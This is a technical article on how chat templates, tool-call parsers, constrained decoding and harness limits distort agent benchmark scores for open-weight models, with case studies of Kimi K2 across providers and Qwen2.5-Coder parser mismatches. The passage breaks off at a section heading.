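# Structured output failures in agent evaluations: how formats, token limits and harnesses distort comparisons of open-weight models

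## How a model's text becomes an action and a score

A structured output failure occurs when a program cannot read a language model's text because the text is not in the required form. That form is usually JSON, a notation for data in named fields, often with a JSON Schema that specifies which fields an object must have and their types. A missing bracket hardly matters to a human reader, but it matters in an AI agent, because a program reads the model's text and acts on it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model coupled with an execution harness. The model proposes actions in text. The harness is the surrounding program that builds the prompts, offers tools, executes the actions, manages the context and determines when to stop.

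An agent benchmark measures how often a model and the software around it reach a required result. In Anthropic's terminology, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, a transcript is the full record of the attempt, and a grader is the logic that scores it. A task might give the agent a software repository with a bug, and the grader might run the repository's tests after the agent stops. The reported score is usually the share of trials that pass, and it is often listed under the model's name alone. But a trial can also fail because software between the model and the grader dropped or misread an action. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the most prone to such failures. Following one action from the model to the grader shows why.

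### One tool call, from definition to score

A tool call is structured text in which a model names a function and gives its arguments. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a documentation page for the Transformers library, gives an example in which a user asks for the current temperature in Paris and the developer offers the model two functions, one for temperature and one for wind speed. The library turns each function's name, argument names, types and description into a JSON Schema. The schema leaves out the code inside the function, so the model has only the schema to go by.

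Gaps in that description produce errors that look like a lack of model ability. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested thirteen models in a harness whose prompt listed tool names and descriptions but no parameter schemas, and showed the call format with a placeholder. The models produced calls that used `duration` where the function expected `duration_minutes`, or that copied the placeholder key `param` verbatim. A grader that checks arguments receives a wrong call, with nothing in it to show that the schema was missing.

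A language model can only continue a sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The serving stack, the software that runs the model and turns requests into prompts and generated text into responses, therefore has to combine the task and tool definitions into one string. The chat template sets the format of that string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that share a base model, Mistral-7B, but mark the speakers with different control tokens, and warns that the wrong tokens would make either model drastically worse. If the template omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. These mistakes don't necessarily raise an error, so the grader may receive fluent text that doesn't complete the task.

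With the right template, the model in the Paris example generates an opening tool-call tag, the line below, and a closing tag.

```
{"arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}, "name": "get_current_temperature"}
```

So far this is only text. The model cannot run the function; it can only request the call. A tool-call parser, usually part of the serving stack, searches the text for the tags, reads the JSON between them and moves the call into a standard field of the response:

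```
"content": null,
"tool_calls": [{"type": "function",
                "function": {"name": "get_current_temperature",
                             "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Paris, France\", \"unit\": \"celsius\"}"}}]
```

If the parser expects different tags, the same generated text comes back as an ordinary message:

```
"content": "(opening tag) {\"arguments\": {\"location\": ... }} (closing tag)",
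"tool_calls": []
```

Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, a guide from the voice-agent company LiveKit, describes agents that read tool-call markup aloud to callers. In a benchmark the failure is harder to notice, because the harness finds no call in the structured field and treats the message as a normal reply. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, point out that several faults produce the same result, a successful web response (HTTP status 200) with an empty list of tool calls, and that a model that attempts no call produces it too. They define a call as masked when C(Y) = 1 and P(Y) is empty, where Y is the raw text, C(Y) equals 1 if an independent check finds an intended call in it, and P(Y) is the parser's output. The definition does not presuppose a bug, since a parser may correctly reject text outside its own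 grammar, in which case the error is pairing that parser with that model.

A call that survives parsing must still fit the tool's schema, which means that the function exists, the required arguments are present and the types match. *Tool Calling*, from the documentation of the widely used serving stack vLLM, lists as a known issue that Llama models may write an array as a string. Other type errors come from the software. OpenAI's interface carries the arguments as a JSON string, whereas Transformers expects a dictionary, and Hugging Face warns that mixing them up can cause errors or odd behaviour. Any output that a program rejects for its form, whatever its content, is a format failure. Some harnesses return the error to the model and let it try again, while others end the run.

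If the call passes, the harness executes the function and appends both the call and its result, here the string "22", to the conversation. The result is the model's next observation, and the chat template has to render it correctly too. Tools can time out and containers can crash. The harness's rules can also keep a valid call from running. In the harness of *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, the parser gave priority to a line that began with "Final Answer", so if a model wrote an action and a final answer in the same message, the episode ended without executing the action. The grader then received an answer that wasn't based on any tool result, which looks much like fabrication.

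Harnesses also differ in what they do when a model's response contains no tool call. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents the standard loop in Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. The loop runs until the model calls a special submit tool, and a model that stops calling tools gets a message encouraging it to continue. If the developer leaves out the submit tool, the agent terminates on the first turn without a call, so an empty list of calls ends the task instead of using up one turn.

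Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, observes that a model that never calls a needed tool and one that calls it but ignores the result can look alike in final accuracy. Masked calls and exhausted limits can also produce zero scores. Evaluators have to decide which of these failures to count against the agent. *MultiVerse* (2026) reruns trials that fail because of rate limits, provider errors or containers that do not start. It scores unparseable tool calls, truncated output and context overflow as failures, on the ground that the agent could have avoided them. That rule is reasonable when the parser and limits suit the model, but when they do not, it penalizes the model for a configuration error it did not make.

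Keeping the raw text helps sort these cases. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) inspects it before any parsing and separates outputs that are empty, outputs with text but no parseable call, and parsed calls with the wrong name or parameters. The empty ones typically come from a token cap or from a prompt that used the whole allowance, which happens most with small Qwen2.5 models and long system prompts. The second group is harder to interpret because it contains refusals and apologies but would also include calls in a syntax that none of the benchmark's parser variants recognised.

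*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the agent solved the task from whether the run ended normally and left something the grader could assess, right or wrong. The share of runs that ended this way is the valid completion rate. A single pass rate mixes task success with valid completion. A valid run may leave the task unsolved, and a run that ended abnormally may still earn credit.

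### Why open-weight models are more exposed

The maker of a closed model runs it on its own servers, or on those of chosen partners, and controls the template and the parser. Most evaluators use an open-weight model on their own machines or through a provider, meaning any company or team that runs the model and offers access to it. Someone other than the maker then has to reproduce the setup. With vLLM, the operator must turn on automatic tool calling, name a parser that fits the model, and sometimes supply a template.

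One Mistral template throws an exception unless tool-call identifiers are exactly nine digits long. vLLM generates longer ones, so it ships altered versions of the template. The vLLM project also recommends a modified template for one of IBM's Granite models, because the original does not work with vLLM at all. The operator also chooses sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, and poor settings can degrade the output without causing a visible failure.

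No common syntax exists that would make this easier. Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified*, an older post, already complained that some models expected tool definitions as JSON schemas and others as Python function headers. On the output side, NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, which documents the company's own serving software, lists more than a dozen formats. A selection:

| Model family | How the model writes a tool call |
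|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | JSON between tool-call tags |
| Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3.5 | XML with a tag for the function |
| GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 | XML with separate tags for argument names and values |
| Llama 4 | a Python list of function calls |
| Phi-4 | the word "functools" followed by JSON |
| Gemma 4 | a grammar of its own, not JSON, with special string delimiters |
| gpt-oss | "Harmony", a format with separate channels |

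Formats also change within a model family. DeepSeek's V3, V3.1, V3.2 and V4 each have their own entry in NVIDIA's list, and Qwen moved from JSON to XML between the generations shown above. If an operator upgrades the model but keeps the old parser, every tool call can fail to parse.

OpenAI's closed models, by contrast, seem to work everywhere, probably because OpenAI does any translation they need before the response leaves its servers. Wilson's explanation is that OpenAI's models emit OpenAI's format natively and need no translation, but this doesn't fit gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight models, which write Harmony and need a parser like any other. LiveKit sells hosted inference and has an interest in arguing that serving quality matters. Still, Wilson's central point, that identical weights can call tools behind one endpoint and fail behind another, follows directly from how the serving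 software works. Wilson's test for this is to send one request with one tool attached and check whether the call comes back in the structured field or in the message text.

### Constraints and limits during generation

Constrained decoding is the most direct remedy for malformed calls. At each step of generation, the serving stack blocks every token that would break the required format. Whether it is switched on depends on settings that readers of a leaderboard rarely see. In vLLM, a request can force a call to a particular function, or require a call to some function, and the software then constrains the arguments to the schema. In the usual "auto" mode, where the model may call a tool or not, vLLM applies the constraint only if at least one tool has the setting `strict: true`, and only with parsers that support it. Otherwise the model writes freely and the parser extracts any calls it can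 recognize. According to an earlier edition of vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the server accepted the `strict` setting but ignored it, while OpenAI's servers enforced it even in auto mode, so two models could receive the same request and only one would have its output constrained. The constraints must also match each model's output format. *Tool Calling and Reasoning*, from the documentation for the constrained decoding library XGrammar, explains that a response may mix reasoning, plain text and tool calls, with tags and an order that differ from model to model. Even when the constraints work, a valid call can still contain a wrong value, such as the wrong city.

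The context limit is the largest number of tokens a model can read and write within one request. Agents reach it because the harness resends the history at every step, and each command output or web page makes that history longer. At the limit, the model may stop in the middle of a call, or the server may refuse the request. A custom loop in UK AISI's Inspect documentation checks whether the model stopped for length, trims old messages and continues. Other harnesses use compaction, which shortens the history to make room. Both methods leave the model with a different record of the task than it would have had under a larger limit. A harness that does neither cannot continue the run.

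A reasoning-token budget limits how many tokens a model may use for thinking before it answers or acts. Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning first, and if the reasoning and the answer share one allowance, a model can reach the right action but run out of tokens before writing it. Wang and Sang had this problem with the open-weight Qwen3 models. Their test allowed 2,048 output tokens, and thinking, which was on by default, used them all before any tool call appeared. They switched thinking off and recorded the change as a departure from their plan, so their results are for Qwen3 without reasoning. Wilson explains that reasoning also complicates parsing, because the server needs one parser to separate the thinking from the response and another to extract the call, and a fault in either can make the call disappear.

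### How small error rates compound

A long task multiplies the chances for something to go wrong. The following numbers are invented. Suppose two models are equally able and each writes a valid call 98% of the time, on tasks that take 30 calls. The first model runs in a harness where one bad call ends the run. Its runs survive with probability

0.98^30 ≈ 0.55.

The second model's harness allows one retry per call. If the retry is independent of the first attempt, a call is lost only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the run survives with probability

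(1 − 0.0004)^30 ≈ 0.99.

If each model solves 60% of the tasks in which its run survives, the benchmark reports 33% for the first and 59% for the second, and the retry policy accounts for the entire gap. A strict harness also enlarges small but real differences between models. A model with 99.5% valid calls would survive 86% of its runs, compared with 55% for the 98% model. If both models had one independent retry per call, that 31-point gap would shrink to about one point.

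The assumption that retries fail independently is optimistic. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews full transcripts of coding agents, reports that a parser bug at the provider OpenRouter garbled the tool arguments of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. In 15 of 21 reviews, the agent retried nearly the same malformed call, even after error messages had listed the missing fields. If a retry works only half the time, the survival rate in the invented example falls from 99% to 74%, and if it never works, the rate returns to 55%. Retries help with occasional errors, but they help much less with a fault in the setup, because it is still there on the second attempt.

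### AgentBench's outcome categories

Evaluators noticed early that runs fail for reasons other than wrong answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight environments and recorded how each run ended. "Complete" meant that the task ended normally, whether or not the answer was right. "Invalid Format" meant that the model had not followed the format instruction, and "Invalid Action" that the format was right but the chosen action was not allowed. Two further categories covered runs that exceeded the context limit and runs that reached the maximum number of turns or fell into repetition. The shares, in per cent of runs across all models, varied enormously between environments:

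| Outcome | Operating system | Database | Card game | Household tasks | Lateral-thinking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.0 | 37.9 | 51.2 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Invalid Format | 0.0 | 53.3 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Invalid Action | 0.9 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Context limit exceeded | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Task limit exceeded | 23.9 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 82.5 |

Models that broke the format in more than half of the database runs never broke it in the operating-system runs. Liu and colleagues attribute invalid formats and actions mostly to poor instruction following, but they also report that the database task checked the format strictly and allowed no retry. They suggest that some models had seen a similar but different format in training and fell back on it. The failure rates therefore partly reflect the task. The harness also kept the context-limit figures low by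 cutting the history to about 3,500 tokens for every model, so only two older models with 2,048-token limits ran over.

The open models, all with 70 billion parameters or fewer, averaged 0.51 on the overall score, while the commercial models averaged 2.15. Much of that gap was surely due to ability, given the models of the time. The shares pool all 27 models, so we can't use them to work out how much of the gap was due to format.

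Later benchmarks divide failures in a similar way. *UniACE* (2026) sorts failed runs into parsing failures, tool invocation errors, reasoning deficits, timeouts, exceeded iteration limits and context overflow. A language model assigns the categories using the agent's final memory, any error message and the evaluation result. If a parser silently drops a call, there is no error message, and the failure can easily be misclassified as a reasoning deficit.

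## Kimi K2: one model, different results on different servers

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how many tool calls a serving stack can lose without reporting an error. Moonshot sells access to the model through its own API, and so do many other companies. After users complained about K2's tool calls, Moonshot released a test that sends 4,000 requests to a provider and checks the calls that come back. In 2025 a contributor to vLLM ran the test on K2's September release, served with vLLM 0.11.0, and described the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Each response carries a finish reason, a field that records why generation stopped:

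| Server | Ordinary reply | Tool call | Other | Calls that failed the schema | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 2,679 | 1,286 | 35 | 0 | 1,286 |
| vLLM 0.11.0, first run | 3,705 | 248 | 44 | 30 | 218 |

In the first run, vLLM produced about a thousand fewer tool calls than Moonshot's API and returned plain text in their place. The problem was not visible in the completion count, because the server returned a finish reason for 3,997 of the 4,000 requests, the same number that completed after all the repairs. An agent benchmark on this server would have made K2 look as if it rarely uses its tools.

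### Three faults between the model and the server

Most of the lost calls came from a missing marker at the end of the prompt. To find it, the post's author applied Kimi's chat template by hand, outside vLLM, and sent the result to a lower-level endpoint that accepts raw text. Most of the failures disappeared even though the weights and inference engine were the same, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

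Kimi's template function has an option, `add_generation_prompt`, that appends the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. The function accepted this option through `**kwargs`, Python's catch-all for arguments that a function doesn't name. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only arguments that a function names, so it dropped the option without an error. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of answering. The failure came from combining two pieces of code that each worked as their developers intended. Moonshot changed the model's configuration to name the option, and the author proposed a change to vLLM that lets standard template options through.

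A smaller group of failures occurred in conversations that already contained tool calls. A model that calls a tool often writes no accompanying text, so the history contains an assistant message with empty content. vLLM converts message content to a standard internal form before it applies the template:

```
content in the request:       ''
content after conversion:     [{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
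```

Kimi's template could handle only strings. When it received a list, it printed the list as raw Python, including the brackets, just before the earlier tool call in the prompt. The model then had to continue from that corrupted history. Wilson's quick check, which sends one request with one tool, would miss this fault because the fault occurs only when the prompt includes a history. Moonshot rewrote the template to handle both strings and lists.

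The last fault was in the parser. Every Kimi tool call has an identifier made of a prefix, the function's name and a running number, such as `functions.search:2`. The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead. vLLM's parser extracted the function's name with code equivalent to this:

```
function_id.split('.')[1].split(':')[0]
```

The code splits the identifier at the dot and takes the second piece. When the identifier had no dot, Python raised an error and the parser discarded the whole call. The function's name and arguments were intact, so the call was masked in Wang and Sang's terms.

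The model's error also had an external cause. Some test conversations contained earlier calls with identifiers like `search:0`, which the model imitated. According to the documentation of the test, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's own API had generated those identifiers. That API renames all earlier identifiers to the standard form before the model reads them, so they caused no problems there, but servers without that step passed them to the model unchanged. Moonshot later added the prefix to the test data and advised providers to do the same with real traffic. On vLLM, fixing the two prompt faults had already made the wrong identifiers much rarer.

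### Calls to tools that were not on offer

With Moonshot's updated template, the model made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 (76%) were valid, according to the table in vLLM's post. That is 4.6 times as many valid calls as in the first run, with the same weights. In the 318 failed calls, the model sometimes called tools that the request did not offer, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer on the list. The post doesn't break down the 318 failures, so they may also include other schema errors.

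Unlike the earlier errors, this one comes from the model. Moonshot's API prevents it with a component called the "Enforcer", which uses constrained decoding to restrict the model to the tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

The API's perfect record therefore reflects the weights together with a working template, a step that cleans up the history and a filter that makes some errors impossible. Such a filter should reduce schema errors to about zero, whatever the weights would have done without it. Comparing this figure with one for another open-weight model that generates freely favours K2 for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. The comparison is biased against K2 when it runs on a plain vLLM server and the competitor is a closed model behind its maker's own safeguards.

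The 318 errors should count against K2 if the goal is to measure what the weights do unaided. They matter less to someone who wants to know how good an agent they can build with K2, since a filter removes them. The error rate also depends on the test. Most agent benchmarks offer the same tools throughout, so the model has fewer chances to call a tool that has been removed.

### The vendor verifier's two measures

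Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that the company built the test because customers chose providers by cost and speed and had no easy way to check performance. Each request contains a conversation and a set of tool definitions. The verifier records whether the response ends in a tool call and, if so, whether the arguments fit the schema. It doesn't run the tool or judge whether the call was useful. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for another evaluation framework, includes a sample request with a rambling chat about phone wallpaper and two available tools, one for searching and one for fetching pages. Moonshot's API answered this request in text, so a provider's response counts as a deviation if it calls the search tool.

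Trigger similarity measures how closely a provider's decisions to call a tool match those of the official API. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the provider's calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the provider also made. For the repaired vLLM server, the published percentages correspond to 1,086 requests on which both called a tool, 239 on which only vLLM did, and 188 on which only the official API did:

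precision = 1,086 / (1,086 + 239) ≈ 0.820

recall = 1,086 / (1,086 + 188) ≈ 0.852

F1 = 2 × 0.820 × 0.852 / (0.820 + 0.852) ≈ 0.836

Models choose tokens partly at random, so even the official API gives different results from run to run. When Moonshot AI ran its own API several times, the F1 score averaged 84% and fell as low as 82.71%. The company therefore accepts anything above 80% for this release. For K2 Thinking, a later version that reasons before it answers, the average was 76% and the threshold is 73%. By this measure, the repaired vLLM server, which scored 84%, performed as well as Moonshot's API. The server's first run could not have scored above 33%, even if all 248 of its calls had matched official ones.

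The score measures resemblance, not correctness. If the official API makes a pointless search, a provider loses points for skipping it.

Schema accuracy is the share of the model's calls that are valid. It doesn't count calls that the model should have made but didn't, so it can be badly misleading on its own. The first vLLM run had a schema accuracy of 88% (218 of 248) and the repaired server had 76%, so a ranking by schema accuracy would have put the broken server ahead.

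### How far providers differed

The latest provider tables in the verifier's repository come from tests that Moonshot AI ran on 15 November 2025. These are Moonshot's figures, and Moonshot competes with most of the companies in them. A selection for the September release:

| Provider or software | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
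| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% | at least 80% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.13% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.52% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.47% | 50.60% |

In the full table, six of the fourteen outside deployments have a schema accuracy between 72% and 76%, seven are above 96%, and only Nebius falls in between. The most likely explanation is that most of the high scorers constrained generation and the six low scorers did not. If so, about three quarters of K2's calls on these requests match the schema without that constraint, and much of the spread between deployments reflects one software option.

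On Groq, every tool call was valid, but the model made fewer calls than on the official API and made them on different occasions. On Nebius, it made about half as many calls as it should have. Constraining the arguments of tool calls would not fix either problem.

For K2 Thinking, schema accuracy ranged from 83.05% at Chutes to 100% at Fireworks and on Moonshot's own endpoints. Chutes returned 3,657 tool calls where the official API made 1,958, so the model there was calling tools almost indiscriminately. A provider's accuracy on one model did not reliably predict its accuracy on another. DeepInfra scored 100% on the September release but 86.91% on K2 Thinking, in tests dated the same day. Moonshot reached many of the providers through OpenRouter, an intermediary whose own software may have caused some of the errors.

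### An earlier case without tool calls

Results also differ between providers on tasks other than tool calling. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times at each of several providers, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports median scores of 93.3% at six providers, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon and 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure. CompactifAI came last with 36.7%, but it sells compressed versions of models, so its score is weak evidence of how well anyone served the original weights.

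A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure's score came from an old version of vLLM, which ignored the reasoning-effort setting and so ran every request at medium effort. The output was well formed and no parser failed, but the model did less reasoning than the evaluator had requested. By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3%, while Amazon stood at 80.0%. Willison called for a conformance suite that providers could run against each new model, and then learned that OpenAI had added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss repository.

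### Provider-side fixes in 2026

Moonshot also widened its own test in 2026. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model, identifies wrong sampling settings as the cause of many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. The new version of the test, Kimi Vendor Verifier, first checks that a provider enforces the right temperature and related parameters. The provider must pass this check before the benchmarks start. Two benchmarks then test how the server processes images. AIME tests long outputs, which expose memory-cache bugs and damage from quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) that short answers hide. The tool-call test remains, and Moonshot also runs SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, but has not released that part. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also promised a public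 leaderboard and early access for providers, so that they can find faults before a release.

Using one temperature for every model can cause problems in an evaluation. Moonshot's API fixes the temperature at 1.0 in thinking mode. Fireworks says it applies the recommended values as defaults but lets customers override them. The same request can therefore fail with a visible error at a provider that enforces the settings, but run at Fireworks under unsuitable settings without an error to alert the evaluator.

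Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes several other repairs the company made for Kimi K2.5. The model occasionally generated its end-of-text token while it was still planning a tool call, so the response ended without the call. Fireworks now blocks that token during thinking, and Moonshot's API has a similar safeguard. Some client libraries sent an empty reasoning field as a null value, which the template printed into the prompt as a word, much as it had once printed the empty list. Under the load of launch day, a misconfigured gateway answered some requests with a success status and an empty body instead of a rate-limit error, so clients did not retry. A benchmark that reruns trials after rate-limit errors, as *MultiVerse* does, would not detect these. Fireworks also reports that K2.5 remains unstable when it combines thinking with tool calls, and attributes this to the model.

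NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) reports a few dozen probe requests per model and assigns each failure either to Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving software, or to the engine and model behind it. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 probes on the released version, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of those failures to Dynamo. In most of the 21, tool-call markup ended up in the reasoning text or the final answer went to the wrong field. On the development version, K2.6 failed only 2 probes, and NVIDIA attributed neither failure to Dynamo. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b failed 14 of 48 on both versions, and NVIDIA attributed 12 of the 14 to the engine or model. K2.6 looked much worse at tool calling than gpt-oss-120b until a software update reversed their order. NVIDIA is judging its own product and describes the causes only as likely, but the fall from 22 failures to 2 doesn't depend on how it assigned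 them.

Constrained decoding can itself introduce a fault. In May 2026, vLLM contributor alexeldeib (2026) described one in *fix: route Kimi forced tools through native parser*. When a request required Kimi K2.6 to call a tool, vLLM constrained the output to a generic JSON format, but the Kimi parser looks for Kimi's own call syntax. The constraint thus steered the model away from the only format the parser could read. The contributor proposed a grammar in Kimi's syntax. A reviewer noticed that the grammar didn't allow a space before the arguments, and recorded outputs showed that K2.6 writes one, so the contributor agreed to loosen it.

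### What newer vLLM releases changed

By October 2026 vLLM could do much of what the Enforcer does. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* reports that the company, which sells hosted models, had used its own modified copy of vLLM to reach full schema accuracy, and that the standard release could do the same as of version 0.31. *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling* (Blanco, 2026) gives Ubicloud's results from Moonshot's tool-call test, in which Kimi K2.6 had a schema accuracy of 92% on vLLM 0.28 without constraints and 100% on version 0.31 with them.

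The new release has a server flag, `--tool-strict-level`, that lets the operator enforce constraints even when a request doesn't specify them. According to CodeReport Global's *vLLM Tool Calls Wrong?* (2026), the `function` level constrains the call's markup and the function's name. That should be enough to prevent calls to unavailable tools. vLLM's documentation also describes an environment variable that turns off strict tool calling in automatic mode, even for tools marked `strict: true`.

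The constraints remain off by default because, as Blanco reports, they break other models, including gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. No single setting is therefore fair to every model, since running them all on vLLM's defaults removes a protection Kimi has on Moonshot's API, while turning the constraints on everywhere handicaps the models that cannot work with them. The sensible course is to configure each model separately and publish the settings with the scores.

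Even the strictest level would not have fixed the first vLLM run of 2025. In automatic mode, the constraints apply only after the model has begun a call, and the model never began most of the thousand missing calls. A server with the same template fault could score 100% on schema accuracy today, and only the low number of calls or the trigger similarity would reveal the fault.

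## Qwen2.5-Coder: a zero score from a mismatched parser

Kimi K2's serving faults lost only some tool calls, but the setup that vLLM's documentation suggests for Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open-weight programming models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can lose all of them. The documentation lists every model whose name begins with "Qwen2.5-" under a parser called `hermes`, and NVIDIA's *tool call parsing* page does the same for Dynamo. The parser is named after Nous Research's Hermes models, which write each call as JSON between a pair of tool-call tags. The larger general-purpose Qwen2.5 models mostly follow this format, but the Coder models leave out the tags and typically put the JSON in a Markdown code block.

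A user reported the mismatch to the vLLM project in January 2026 and published a replacement parser with a matching chat template. The report was closed as "not planned". Wang and Sang then measured how the mismatch affects benchmark scores by comparing two setups on vLLM 0.27.1. The documented setup combines the Hermes parser with the model's own chat template. The dedicated setup uses the user's parser and template. The template's worked examples place calls between tags containing the word "tools", and the parser looks for those tags.

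### Two setups on the Berkeley leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used test of tool calling. For a single call, the scorer converts the model's output into a syntax tree and compares the function's name and arguments with the accepted answers, so differences in spacing don't affect the score. In the multi-turn tasks, the model works on a simulated system over several requests, and the scorer checks the system's state after each turn (EvalScope, *bfcl v3*).

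Wang and Sang ran the 7-billion-parameter Coder model on 100 simple Python calls and 100 multi-turn tasks, which involve file systems, vehicles and trading accounts. The weights, cases, decoding settings and scorer stayed the same in both setups:

| | Documented setup | Dedicated setup |
|---|---|---|
| Official score, simple calls | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Official score, multi-turn tasks | 0.00 | 0.19 |
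| First responses with a parsed call, of 200 | 0 | 196 |
| First responses with an unparsed JSON call, of 200 | 166 | 0 |

The documented setup produced no request errors. In 166 of its 200 first responses, the model wrote a JSON object that named an available tool and gave its arguments, but the server returned all 166 objects as ordinary text.

On simple calls, the repair raises the model's score from zero to nearly perfect. On multi-turn tasks, 98 of the 100 runs executed at least one call after the repair, but only 19 succeeded. Most of the remaining failures therefore happened even though tool calls were working, and they probably reflect the model's own limits.

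A server that drops every call would still pass some BFCL items, whatever the model had written. According to Stanford AIMS's *BFCL*, a summary of the benchmark's 4,133 items, there are requests that no available function can satisfy, and the right response to them is to make no call.

### Why replacing one component did nothing

The dedicated setup changes both the template and the parser. To separate them, Wang and Sang ran all four combinations and counted how many of the 200 first responses yielded a parsed call:

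| | Model's own template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

With its own template, the model writes JSON without tags, so the dedicated parser, which needs "tools" tags, finds nothing. The examples in the dedicated template get the model to write those tags, but the Hermes parser requires different ones. An operator who troubleshoots in the usual way, by changing one component at a time, would see zero after each change and could easily conclude that the model cannot call tools. Official benchmark scores exist only for the two setups in the first table, so the four-way comparison covers only parsing.

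Neither parser has a bug here. The source code in vLLM's *hermes_tool_parser* begins with a check equivalent to this:

```
if opening_tag not in text:
    return tools_called = False, tool_calls = [], content = text
```

The parser treats text without the opening tag as an ordinary reply, so it returns the text unchanged and logs no error. If the tag is present but the JSON after it is invalid, the parser logs an exception, but the client still receives the same empty list. Wang and Sang reran the Hermes extraction code on 4,254 stored first responses from all their experiments and found no call that the server had missed but its own code would accept.

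The template also worked as designed. It tells the model about the tools and asks for the Hermes format, but the Coder models don't write in that format. An operator who checks the template to see whether the model supports tools would conclude that it does.

A more forgiving parser could accept any JSON that looks like a call, but it might also execute an example from the model's explanation. The practical error was treating "Qwen2.5" as one format when two branches of the family behave differently. Wang and Sang call their baseline "documented" because it follows vLLM's advice for the family, but they note that vLLM never guaranteed this advice for the Coder models. They have no evidence of how many people use the setup, so the study doesn't show that any published leaderboard score is wrong.

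### Masked calls and rereading the same text

A call counts as masked only if the model's raw text contained it. This excludes cases where a setting changes the text the model generates, such as the strict mode that stopped Llama 3.1 8B from calling the wrong tool in another of the study's experiments.

This distinction makes the jump from 0.00 to 0.96 harder to interpret, because the dedicated template also changes what the model reads. Its worked examples might have taught the model to write better calls. To check this, Wang and Sang searched the 100 simple-call responses from the documented setup with a plain JSON extractor that had no access to the answers. It recovered 97 calls, and 92 passed the official checker, so the model had already written at least 92 correct calls in the run that scored zero. The four-point difference between 92 and 96 could come from the template, the extractor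 or both.

The same procedure can't produce a corrected score for the multi-turn tasks. If the harness had executed the first call, the model would have seen a result and written something else on the next turn, so the stored text after that point doesn't show what the model would have done.

An earlier example of scoring the same outputs with different parsers comes from computer security and involves neither tools nor a serving stack. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) tested TinyLlama, a small open-weight model with 1.1 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to label security logs by threat type and severity. Their strict parser searched for a field called `THREAT_TYPE`, but the model wrote `Threat Type`, with a space instead of an underscore. The parser ignored capitalization but not that difference, so it discarded every threat label and reported 0% accuracy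 on 50 logs. A more tolerant parser reported 76% on the same outputs. Severity accuracy was 58% with both parsers, because `Severity` is a single word and the strict parser could find it.

Claude Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic, scored 88% with the tolerant parser. An evaluator who used the strict parser on the small model would have reported an 88-point gap between the two models, instead of the 12 points found with the tolerant parser.

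The field name may not account for all 76 points. The tolerant parser also maps detailed labels to broader categories, so that a specific kind of SQL injection counts as "SQL injection". Garware and Zisad changed both at once and did not measure how often the mapping turns a wrong answer into a right one. It is also strange that the model got every log right in ten categories and every log wrong in the other three, which had four logs each. The paper attributes these failures to reconnaissance, brute-force attacks and credential stuffing looking alike in a single log entry. That is plausible, but a mapping that mishandled those three labels would produce the same pattern.

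The paper recommends treating published accuracy figures from such parsers as lower bounds. This goes too far, since an overly permissive parser can also raise a score.

### Larger models lost more calls

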